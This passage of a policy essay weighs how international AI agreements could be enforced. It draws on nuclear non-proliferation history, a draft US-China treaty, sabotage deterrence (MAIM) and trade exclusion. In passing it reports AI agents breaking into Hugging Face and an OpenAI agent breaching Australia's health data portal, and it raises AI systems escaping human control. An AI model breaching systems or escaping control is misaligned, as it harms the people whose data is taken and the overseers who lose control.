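| Syria, 2011 | Found noncompliance and reported it | The Council took no action |
| South Korea, 2004 | Expressed serious concern but found no noncompliance | South Korea cooperated, and the Board did not report the case |
| Egypt, 2005 | Endorsed a report that expressed concern but found no noncompliance | The Director General sent the Board no further special report |

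None of the five nuclear-weapon states appears. Their absence is weak evidence that the Agency protects powerful states, since the treaty gives it so little to enforce against them. The handling of South Korea and Egypt is more informative, because both had full safeguards obligations and were friends of the United States.

South Korea told the Agency in August 2004 that its scientists had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers four years earlier. Inspectors then learned of other undeclared work, including plutonium separation experiments in the early 1980s. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. The US State Department's Korea desk did not want an ally treated like Iran, while Undersecretary John Bolton suggested that reporting the case to the Council could help prove South Korea's innocence. At the Board's November meeting, the American ambassador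 argued that the violation was not worth reporting.

Pierre Goldschmidt, then the Agency's deputy head for safeguards, thought the decision set an unfortunate precedent and was at least partly politically motivated. He pointed out that South Korea had refused inspectors access to its laser center in 2002 and 2003. In a later analysis, Goldschmidt (2009) called the South Korean and Egyptian cases clear violations. *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance*, another of his articles (Goldschmidt, 2009), adds that Iran tried to exploit these inconsistencies in its defense.

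The Board's defenders could point out that the amounts were tiny and that South Korea cooperated, although the Board found Romania in noncompliance over only about 100 milligrams of plutonium. The comparison is imperfect because Romania's new government had asked for the inspection, apparently to discredit the Communist leader it had replaced, and so did not object to the finding. Also, from 2003 the Agency's staff stopped using the word "noncompliance" in such reports and left that judgment to the Board. Alliance politics probably helped South Korea, but it was not the only reason for the mild outcome, since Libya, which was not an American ally, also received gentle treatment once it gave up its program.

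The Board has also become more divided. Votes to find a state noncompliant fell from 31 in the Iraqi case to 17 in the Syrian one. Findlay attributes much of the decline to a split between Western and nonaligned members, but adds that the later cases were technically harder and had more ambiguous evidence.

Iran has faced the heaviest consequences in recent years. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board again found it in noncompliance. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June, both without Security Council authorization. UN sanctions returned that September. Israel had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States was exempt from the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons.

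A paper by the Dutch think tank HCSS (2025) cites the strikes as part of a wider failure. It argues from the experiences of Ukraine, Libya, North Korea and Iran that the nuclear order rewards countries that build weapons and endangers those that comply. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil, and Russia later invaded it. North Korea kept its program, and no country has bombed it. If an AI regime exempted the countries with the strongest systems, other governments could draw the same lesson and try to reach the frontier before anyone stopped them.

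### The duty that no court could enforce

The five nuclear-weapon states accepted an obligation in return for their status. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, and only countries that have nuclear weapons can disarm. The article sets no deadline, and the treaty contains no penalty for ignoring it.

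In July 1996 the International Court of Justice gave the UN General Assembly an advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons. The judges unanimously found that states must pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament. However, advisory opinions are not binding, and the Court had no way to follow it up.

The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s, sought a binding judgment from the Court in 2014 by filing applications against all nine nuclear-armed countries. Only the cases against the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan went forward. The other six countries, including the United States, Russia and China, had not accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction and did not consent to the cases against them.

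In October 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases. It held that no legal dispute existed when the Marshall Islands filed, because the respondents could not have been aware that it opposed their conduct. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided it. The Court never ruled on whether any of the respondents had broken its duty to negotiate.

These cases bear on a compromise often proposed in debates about AI, in which the leading countries would keep their freedom for now and promise to accept limits later. The nuclear powers made such a promise in 1968. They later reduced their arsenals considerably, mostly through agreements between Washington and Moscow, but other countries could not force them to. Countries that accept an AI exemption in return for a promise would be wise to ask for a deadline and a consequence for missing it.

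### How India got an exception

A formal exemption can also spread to countries that never qualified for it. After India's 1974 nuclear test, nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on guidelines for sensitive exports. The group later made comprehensive safeguards a condition for most nuclear sales to countries outside the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. India would not accept those safeguards and was largely cut off from the trade.

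In September 2008 the group waived that condition for India after the United States lobbied hard for it. India agreed to put its civilian reactors under safeguards but kept its weapons program and stayed outside the treaty. The Agency's conclusions for 2024 still list India, Israel and Pakistan as the three countries where inspectors cover only particular facilities and materials.

The waiver may well have brought more of India's reactors under inspection than a continued boycott would have, as its supporters could argue. But the penalty for staying outside the treaty disappeared once a superpower wanted a closer relationship with India. In an AI regime, the list of exempt countries would come under the same pressure whenever a rising developer became a useful partner.

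### The case for exempting the strongest

Defenders of the nuclear exemption argue that equal rules were never achievable. The United States proposed international oversight of atomic energy soon after the Second World War, but the plan failed. Carl Robichaud, a nuclear policy specialist at Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. On this view, the superpowers would not have joined a treaty that required them to disarm at once, and exempting them secured the help of the countries best able to stop others from building the bomb.

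Far fewer countries acquired nuclear weapons than most experts had expected. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. In 1975, a year after India's test, the CIA listed ten more countries that might develop them. Only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa have done so since 1974, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads.

The treaty alone does not explain this. Robichaud compares the treaty in its early years to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier. He also credits security guarantees for allies, export controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and a growing norm against acquiring the bomb. Most of these depended on the exempt powers. The United States protected allies that gave up nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in the Warsaw Pact.

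Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, offers the best evidence that the threat of punishment worked on weaker countries. Sanctions against nuclear programs appear to fail most of the time, which Miller attributes to a selection effect. Since Congress wrote sanctions into law in the late 1970s, leaders have been able to foresee the punishment, and those whose countries depend heavily on the United States decide not to start a program. Only isolated governments go ahead, and sanctions rarely stop them. Counting only the sanctions that were imposed therefore misses the many cases in which the threat was enough.

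Miller tested this with statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. According to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of him, nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since. South Korea and Taiwan both started programs but gave them up for fear of damaging their ties with Washington. In an ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book, the reviewer Julia MacDonald found the argument about sanctions convincing.

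The effect of threatened sanctions is hard to separate from the effect of American protection. A country that depends on the United States for its security has more to lose from American sanctions, but it also has less need for a bomb while the alliance lasts. Either could explain why it never starts a weapons program. The statistics also come from a period when Washington could withdraw both trade and military support, and an AI regime might be able to withdraw only one of these.

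In the compliance inequality, p × L > G, dependence on Washington makes L large, and the laws passed by Congress raised p. This works for countries in Taiwan's position, but it gives no reason to expect a similar effect on the United States, which cannot depend on its own protection, or on China, which does not want that protection. Miller's findings support the claim that a regime can control weaker countries while its strongest members are exempt. They are also consistent with the pessimistic view that a regime can control only weaker countries.

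Using a formal model and historical evidence, Coe and Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the regime rested on collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union. In their account, the two rivals cooperated because both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, including to their own allies, and together they could impose this on other countries. The usual account describes a bargain in which the non-nuclear countries gave up weapons in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the agreement between the superpowers mattered more than anything they offered other countries.

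The United States and China could have a similar interest in AI. Each might prefer one rival at the frontier to ten, and each would find it easier to restrain other countries if the other superpower did not supply them. But China's resistance in the North Korean case shows the limits of such cooperation, which lasts only as long as each superpower cares more about keeping the technology from spreading than about strengthening an ally.

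### A non-proliferation agreement for chips

The proposal that follows the nuclear model most closely is *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge. Belfield first asks governments to regulate frontier developers at home. An International AI Agency would then set common safeguards and check whether each country's rules meet them. Finally, a Secure Chips Agreement would bar its members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to countries the agency had not found compliant.

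Under the penalty, a country that did not meet the safeguards could not buy enough chips for a frontier training run until it did. Belfield argues that this would be effective because companies cannot avoid it by stockpiling chips. New generations replace old ones so fast that a company without new supplies soon falls behind.

Belfield also thinks chips would be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three, based in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The agreement would begin with a registry that tracks each chip from factory to data center, and reports from six large companies could be enough to start it. Random audits would follow, and chips could later have features that confirm their location. One method sends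 a chip a coded challenge and measures how long the reply takes, since a reply from a chip smuggled to another continent takes longer. Chips could even need a regularly renewed electronic certificate to keep working.

The proposal would require every member to meet the safeguards, but the United States would probably be exempt in practice. Its companies design most of the chips, and the other suppliers rely on it for protection. If the agency found that Washington had let a favored developer skip a safety assessment, the Netherlands and Taiwan would have to lead the punishment by withholding chipmaking machines and finished chips. They could cause real damage, but their reliance on American protection gives them strong reasons not to try.

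Belfield considers an agency of American allies more likely than one that includes China, given US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese objections to existing export controls, and Western fears of espionage. China could in principle earn access to chips by meeting the safeguards. Until then it would be a target of the regime, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the Soviet Union the same privileges as the United States. Such an agreement would lack the second enforcer that made the nuclear order effective.

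Belfield accepts that critics may attack the plan, like the nuclear treaty, for allowing some countries a dangerous capability and denying it to others. Large chip buyers without strong AI rules, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent it. Controls also encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries. In 2024 Belfield expected China to need years if not decades to build its own supply chain. That may prove right for the whole chain, but Alibaba's in-house chips suggest that some Chinese developers already depend less on imports.

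### What does not carry over from nuclear weapons to AI

The nuclear treaty defined nuclear powers by a single event that other countries could detect, a test explosion before a fixed date. AI has no marker as clear or as lasting. A country that tested a bomb in 1964 is still a nuclear power, but a developer that led the field two years ago may have fallen well behind. A treaty that exempted countries by name could therefore end up privileging one that no longer has a leading developer, and if it instead used a performance threshold with a future date, companies would race to cross it in time.

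The countries outside the exempt group would also give up more than they do under the nuclear treaty. Article IV of that treaty confirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy, so they can have power stations without bombs. With AI, the same model may write software, run a laboratory and plan a cyberattack. Robichaud argues in Asterisk that separating military from peaceful uses is not the main challenge, because safety experts worry just as much about powerful civilian systems that act against their makers' intentions. A country that agreed to stay behind the frontier would therefore risk losing much of the economic benefit, unless the leaders shared it. That raises G, the gain from defiance, for the countries the regime is supposed to control.

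The most serious problem with this view is that the most dangerous AI work may take place in the exempt countries. A nuclear warhead in a superpower's arsenal is dangerous mainly if someone decides to use it or mishandles it. Each additional nuclear country adds leaders who could do either, so limiting the number of countries reduces the risk even if the first five keep their weapons. A frontier AI system could be dangerous while its developer is still training or testing it, even if nobody intends harm, and most of the leading laboratories are in the two countries that would be exempt.

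The larger the share of the total danger that comes from exempt developers, the less of it a regime can remove. Even if the regime controlled everyone else perfectly, it could remove at most 80 percent of the danger if exempt developers accounted for 20 percent, and at most 20 percent if they accounted for 80 percent. These percentages are invented, and the calculation leaves out indirect effects, such as an exemption encouraging the leaders to race.

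The value of s depends on the danger being considered. If the main worry is that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen, s may be fairly low, because a capable model in the hands of a careless developer anywhere could help them. In that case there is a good case for stopping the spread of such models first, but the exempt countries would still need to keep their own models secure, because a stolen or published model is far easier to copy than a warhead. If the main worry is that a new system will escape human control, s is probably high. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, ran on models from OpenAI, which would be exempt.

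The nuclear record is not reassuring here, because the regime was weakest at restraining the countries it exempted. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union still had some 57,000 nuclear weapons between them, according to Robichaud's essay. The world survived those arsenals partly because the weapons did nothing until someone ordered their use, and an AI regime could not rely on the same being true of AI systems.

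Defenders of an exemption can fairly answer that the United States and China could still regulate their own companies, and Belfield's plan also starts with domestic regulation. But a government that holds back a leading developer has to worry that its rival will not do the same. An exemption does not address that worry, because it frees both governments from showing each other what their companies are building.

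## The view that the United States and China could enforce the rules on each other

On this view, a regime needs no authority above the United States and China, because each can enforce the rules on the other through reciprocity. Each government would threaten to answer a violation with a matching one of its own. If Washington let an American company exceed an agreed limit on training, Beijing would let Chinese companies exceed it too.

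A threat to resume developing AI at full speed is easier to believe than a threat of costly sanctions. Once its rival has broken the agreement, a country usually has nothing to lose by resuming, because the alternative is to hold back alone.

### A treaty run by two governments

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a full draft treaty that the United States and China would run together. They want to stop everyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, until the catastrophic risks are under control. They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

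The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that many, so the ban would stop frontier development everywhere, including in the two superpowers. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Any set of chips more powerful than those 16 would have to be kept in a declared, monitored facility, where its owner could keep running existing models.

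Article III puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The Council decides by consensus, and each member can also veto the decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. Under Article XI, any country in the treaty may complain about another, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the Council may find a violation and require more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. But neither article bars an accused member from taking part in the decision, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself, as a country with a veto can on the Security Council.

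Surprise inspections have the same weakness. Under Article X, a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council calling for an inspection, but the Council needs consensus to call for one, and the inspected country has to approve the inspectors.

Each superpower could largely do alone what the Council cannot. Both would run their own verification through their intelligence agencies, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned. China could block an official finding against a Chinese company, but it could not stop the United States from reaching its own conclusion. Article IV lets each superpower refuse the other's training runs, and Article XII lets any member act against a violator without the Council's approval.

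### Refusing a rival permission

Article IV comes closest to revoking a license. If an American laboratory wants to train a model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, inspectors from both superpowers must be present at the data center and approve in writing before training starts. The Chinese inspectors can withhold their approval or demand changes. China can penalize the laboratory this way with little harm to itself, because it loses no exports by refusing.

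American inspectors could just as easily retaliate by refusing the next Chinese run, whether or not they had a safety reason. If both sides kept refusing, neither country would train anything above 10^22 FLOP. That might suit Scher and colleagues, who want development to stop, but it would ruin a regime meant to let careful developers continue and to penalize careless ones.

A refusal also works only if the host government respects it. The draft does not let the inspectors switch off the other country's data center. If Washington let the laboratory go ahead anyway, Beijing would benefit from knowing of the violation at once, but it would still have to decide how to respond. Scher and colleagues mention stronger tools, such as switches inside the chips that would let either government permanently shut down the other's clusters, but left them out of the draft.

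The power to refuse permission covers only medium-sized models, because training above 10^24 FLOP is banned, apart from possible exceptions for activities such as safety testing and medical technology. A superpower that wanted its champion to train frontier models would have to break the treaty, openly or in secret, and the other superpower's main peaceful response would be to stop complying as well.

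### How patient the governments must be

Whether that answer deters a violation depends on how much each government cares about the future. Game theorists study the problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate. Let each superpower decide in every period, say a year, whether to keep the limits or break them. The payoffs per period are

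- R = 3 for each if both keep the limits,
- P = 1 for each if both break them and race,
- T = 5 for a government that breaks them while the other keeps them, which leaves the other with less than 1.

The numbers are illustrative, and the letters do not carry over from the compliance inequality. If the two governments faced this choice only once, each would break the limits whatever it expected the other to do. If they face it repeatedly, each has a reason to comply, because a violation ends future cooperation.

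Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on the next period compared with this one. At δ = 0.9, a benefit of 10 in the next period counts as 9 now. δ is lower if leaders are impatient or think the agreement may soon collapse for other reasons.

Suppose each government keeps the limits until the other breaks them and then races forever. A government that always complies gets 3 in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A government that breaks the limits gets 5 once and 1 in every later period. It has no reason to do so if

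R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 0.5

So restraint holds if both governments value the next period at least half as much as the present one, which does not require much patience.

Compliance requires more patience if a violation stays hidden. If the rival needs three periods to notice, the violator collects 5 three times before the race begins. The condition is then δ³ ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.79. A patient government might have a weight of 0.95 but expect a 20 percent chance each year that the treaty will fall apart anyway. Its effective weight would be 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, so it would cheat.

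Hidden violations are a realistic concern. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) worried that the United States and China might each put some chips aside before monitoring began and move top scientists into secret projects. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that finding hidden computing capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail.

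AI could also break an assumption on which the whole calculation rests, that a rival can always restore the balance by racing. Suppose the rival notices after one period, but there is a chance w that the violator has by then gained a lead that nobody can close, worth V = 9 in every later period. Otherwise both race and get 1. The average payoff after the violation rises from P to P + w(V − P), and the condition becomes

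δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P − w(V − P))

With a 10 percent chance of a lasting lead, the threshold is 2/(4 − 0.8) = 0.625. With a 25 percent chance, it is 2/(4 − 2) = 1, so no amount of patience is enough. A one-in-four chance of 9 and a three-in-four chance of 1 average 3 per period, the same as restraint, and the violator also gains an extra 2 at the start.

| When the rival notices | Chance of a lasting lead | Lowest δ at which restraint holds |
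|---|---|---|
| After one period | 0 | 0.5 |
| After three periods | 0 | 0.79 |
| After one period | 10% | 0.625 |
| After three periods | 10% | 0.855 |
| After one period | 25% | 1 (never in practice) |

Nobody knows how large w is, and researchers disagree. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) reports that Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt either country could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country that fully automated AI research could pull so far ahead that its rivals never caught up. If they are right, the threat to resume racing is weakest against a country that breaks the rules by fully automating AI research, which is the violation that matters most.

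The threat also loses its force if the government making it is afraid of the technology. Scher describes building superintelligence as self-destructive, because a system that did not share its makers' aims would kill everyone, including them. A government that believed this would want to stop the other side's project and would gain nothing by starting a second one.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Article XII of the draft treaty would allow the United States and China to enforce the rules on each other. If there is credible evidence that a country is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules, any member may take "Protective Actions" against it. Except in emergencies, the member must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. After that it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips or, as a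 last resort, destroy hardware by military force. It must state publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop. The Council reviews the action afterward, but because the Council decides by consensus, a superpower could block any criticism of its own attack.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had proposed this kind of deterrence a few months earlier in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. As AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* summarizes their reasoning, a state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and could endanger everyone if it loses control. Rivals have reason to prevent both outcomes, so they would probably threaten sabotage, and the threat alone might be enough to deter a state from building it.

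The two proposals differ mainly in how much the superpowers have to agree on. The simplest form of MAIM needs no treaty, since governments can spy on and attack each other's data centers without one. The draft treaty would add common limits, inspectors and declared locations. It would also gather chips into fewer places, and Scher and colleagues note that this would make them easier to disable. In both proposals the rival decides for itself whether a violation has occurred, so the accused cannot veto the response.

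Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM aims to stop a project before it succeeds. In the compliance inequality, p × L > G, successful sabotage takes away the gain G and may do additional damage D. The loss L is therefore G + D, and the condition becomes

p × D > (1 − p) × G

where p is the chance that the rival attempts sabotage and succeeds. In the earlier example a superpower gained 50 from defiance. If sabotage has an 80 percent chance of success, the additional damage has to exceed 12.5 to deter it.

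Some critics think this additional damage would be close to zero. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, object that a state loses its program whether it gives it up or a rival wrecks it, so it might as well try. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, also doubts that sabotage would do enough damage to deter a determined rival.

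Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still be useful if a state kept racing. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, leaving less for research, and its rivals could escalate in response to each step it took. Continuing to race would reveal its intentions too. The treaty would also add to D, because a country might lose its chips in an attack but could keep using them for existing models if it complied.

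The larger difficulty is retaliation. Under Article XII, members promise not to answer a proper Protective Action with reprisals, but a government that had just broken the treaty's central rule would hardly feel bound by this one. Scher and colleagues support the article with three precedents: the Stuxnet cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. The precedents show that powerful states sometimes attack weaker ones to stop a weapons program, which is consistent with the view that only weaker members can be punished.

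A covert cyberattack is easier to imagine between superpowers than an airstrike, and Hendrycks and Khoja think AI developers are vulnerable to it because security at most laboratories is lax. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missile strikes and would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja don't want states to protect their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. But companies have good reasons to protect their models from theft, and the same defenses would make sabotage harder.

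### What happened to two arms treaties

The United States and Russia have long experience with reciprocal enforcement. Both the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles and New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, made the two parties responsible for checking each other. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors at the gates of former missile factories could weigh and scan departing vehicles but could not enter the factories.

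The INF Treaty was supposed to last indefinitely. Scher and colleagues recount that the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it, and that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty's limits either. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, the United States responded by withholding data of its own, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

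Supporters of reciprocity can reasonably point out that the INF Treaty lasted more than thirty years, a long time for two hostile powers to keep a deep agreement without a judge or a police force. If Russia did cheat, it eventually faced a consequence, since the United States was free to build the same missiles. Barnett (2026) draws a similar lesson in *The Closing Window* from the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

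Still, the US withdrawal from the INF Treaty ended the rule for both countries without bringing Russia back into compliance. They could tolerate this because each could still deter the other with the rest of its arsenal. If an AI treaty ended the same way, it would leave the unrestricted race that the treaty was supposed to prevent. A superpower that valued the treaty highly might ignore a violation to preserve it, and its rival might count on that.

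Repairing an AI agreement after a violation would also be harder than repairing a missile treaty. Inspectors can watch a country destroy a missile, but Barnett argues that nobody can yet verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a trained model, because the files are easy to copy and ordinary training produces many copies. A superpower that wanted to comply again could shut down the data center, but it could not prove that it had deleted the model trained there. Its rival would have to keep watching for the model indefinitely or treat the violator's lead as permanent.

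### Whether alarmed governments would enforce

Barnett, who is also at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the draft treaty, considers the objection that leaders may be unwilling to commit to serious enforcement, especially military action, in which case nobody would fear it. He replies that leaders alarmed enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be alarmed enough to enforce the limits on others.

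This argument is stronger than it may seem because it applies only to a world in which the treaty already exists. Neither superpower would give up frontier AI unless it thought the danger was extreme. B, the value of upholding the rule, would therefore be far higher in that world than it is today, and G could even be negative. If G were negative, T would fall below R in the repeated game, and neither superpower would need to be patient to show restraint.

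Mutual enforcement works only if both governments stay alarmed about AI. A superpower is most likely to break the limits after it has stopped believing in the danger, perhaps because its scientists think they have found a safe method. It then has much more to gain from defiance, and the other government, still as frightened as before, has to enforce the limits against it.

Enforcing the rules on a rival can also be more dangerous than obeying them. Closing one's own data centers means losing money and growth, but bombing a data center in Nevada or Inner Mongolia risks war between nuclear powers. A president could sincerely think AI dangerous enough to justify the closures and still be unwilling to order the bombing. Barnett's argument is more convincing for milder steps, such as refusing training runs, cutting off chips or covertly sabotaging a project.

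What the leaders fear also matters. A government that fears the technology has a reason to stop everyone, including itself, while one that fears only its rival's success has a reason to sabotage the rival and continue its own program. American policy in late 2026 looks more like the second, since Trump and Bessent both talk of keeping the lead. That kind of fear could support deterrence by sabotage, but it would not produce a treaty in which both countries accept limits. Barnett's reply therefore makes it more plausible that a strict treaty would be enforceable once signed, but no more likely that the superpowers would sign one.

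### What remains for everyone else

Other countries would have few powers under the draft treaty. A French developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors to train a model with more than 10^22 FLOP, while France would have no say over American or Chinese training runs. The Council could amend the treaty by itself under Article XIV, and other members could only make recommendations. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips.

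In return, members could keep using their chips under supervision and would get some protection from a technology that Scher and colleagues consider a threat to everyone. They could file complaints, request inspections and attend some Council meetings by invitation. Article XII also gives every member the right to take Protective Actions, but few countries besides the superpowers could use it against the United States or China.

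Their place in the chip supply chain gives Taiwan and the Netherlands more leverage than these rules suggest. The draft would let the Council admit countries with this kind of influence, but under the consensus rule each new member would also get a veto. Taiwan's case is harder because of its status, but Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept inspections and declare itself bound without signing, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

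Barnett expects that a regime could start with an American-Chinese agreement and that each superpower would then bring in its allies. He adds that this would be harder if AI development spread to more countries or if fewer countries sided clearly with either power. A third country with a strong developer could undermine the agreement even if both superpowers kept to it. Scher and colleagues estimate that without enforcement elsewhere, the next-closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

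Whether or not rule by two powers would be legitimate, reciprocity leaves a gap in protection for other countries. A superpower withdraws its restraint when a violation threatens its own interests, and it has little reason to do so for another country's sake. When Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached its health data portal, the harm fell on neither superpower. Under the draft treaty, Australia could complain about a breach of the rules, but the Council could act against the United States only if Washington agreed. China could respond on its own, but it would have to risk its bargain with the United States for an American ally. If Washington and Beijing overlooked each other's violations, no other member could make them stop.

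## The view that a company can be penalized even when its government cannot

A leading AI developer depends partly on foreign customers, suppliers and investors. On this view, foreign governments can punish the company by cutting it off from them, even if its own government opposes the rule it broke.

### Enforcement by exclusion

Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) named this kind of enforcement in *Outcasting*. Outcasting means denying a rule-breaker the benefits of cooperation and membership. They were answering the old objection that international law cannot be real law because it has no police, and they argue that law has often worked without police. Medieval Iceland left private individuals to enforce a sentence of outlawry, and the medieval Church excommunicated people who defied it.

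The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is a modern example. It limits how much of certain chemicals each member may produce and consume. If one member exceeds its limit, the others would only harm themselves by making more of the chemicals in return. So the treaty also gives members the right to trade the listed substances with each other, which a member can lose by breaking the rules. Similarly, governments too afraid of AI to resume racing could still stop buying from the company behind a dangerous project.

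Outcasting needs no power over the target's territory as long as the benefit depends only on what the outcasters do, as in a boycott, where they stop trading with the target. A permission is different because the target can act without it. A port can forbid a substandard tanker to sail, but if the crew sails anyway, someone has to stop the ship by force. An AI license is also a permission, and a developer can ignore its revocation if the host government lets it. To punish a protected company, a regime would have to back the revocation with a boycott.

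Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that outcasting does little to a country that already has few dealings with others, such as Burma under military rule. They also acknowledge that it favors powerful states, because the more a member contributes to the common benefits, the more everyone else loses by excluding it.

Hathaway and Shapiro give the example of a dispute between Antigua and the United States over American restrictions on internet gambling. Antigua won at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and an arbitrator allowed it to suspend up to $21 million a year in obligations to protect American intellectual property. Antigua had not used this right when they wrote. The sum was a small fraction of what Antigua had asked for, and in 2007 the United States supplied 58.2 percent of its imports and bought 23.5 percent of its exports. Antigua also relied on the United States for its security.

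### An organization that certifies countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would enforce its standards by exclusion. National regulators, rather than the organization, would license large training runs (above 10^24 FLOP, for example), the companies that carry them out, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data center that rented computing power to an unlicensed company could lose its own license. The organization would certify a country only if it had adopted these rules and could enforce them.

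Members would bar imports of products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. They could also stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to that country.

Normally each government would prefer to let others bear the cost of such a ban. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest requiring each country to write the trade bans into its own law before it can be certified. Enforcement would then be the default, and a government that wanted to keep trading with a violator would have to change its law and risk its own certification. They accept that this version would be harder to launch, and warn that if a key state left, others might follow, and the regime could fall back to its weaker form or collapse.

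Trager and colleagues point to aviation, shipping and finance as areas where similar arrangements already work. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, evaluates countries and publishes lists of those with weak controls. According to its own figures, 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. Trager and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen as a result.

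The FATF's record with powerful countries is less encouraging. In 2025 its black list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but it never put the country on a list. The United States did much better on most other standards, so its absence from the lists may not have been due to favoritism. Still, the case is no evidence that the FATF could exclude a superpower.

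### What would happen to an uncertified superpower

The proposed certification test applies to any jurisdiction, so the United States, if uncertified, would face the same trade bars as an uncertified Malta. Members would have to stop importing American AI products, and the Netherlands and Taiwan might have to cut off supplies, as under Belfield's chip agreement. China, if uncertified, would lose access to members' markets and to any inputs it still bought from them.

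If members took the import bar literally, it might soon cover a large share of American and Chinese exports, because companies use AI to write software, design parts and run factories. Barring all of those exports would amount to a general trade war. A bar limited to AI models and services would cost members less but would also hurt its targets less. It would be hard to apply to models that anyone can download, and Trager and colleagues concede that software is more difficult to control than physical goods.

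Certification by country also spreads the penalty. If the US government let one developer skip a required assessment, every American AI company could lose its foreign customers. Those companies would have a strong reason to lobby the government to comply. But the government could more easily present the penalty as an attack on the whole country, and the members would lose many suppliers that had done nothing wrong.

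The proposal covers only civilian AI. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Trager, Kreps and Harack exclude systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes, which they expect to need separate rules. A superpower determined to protect its champion could therefore put the disputed project under direct military authority. The company's commercial products would still need a certified host country, but the organization would have no say over the project.

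The superpowers would probably also help run the organization. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for those most advanced in nuclear technology. They see this as a way to keep powerful states in the regime, and they also want safeguards against political misuse. But the United States and China could then help decide whether they themselves met the standards.

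### Boeing's 737 MAX

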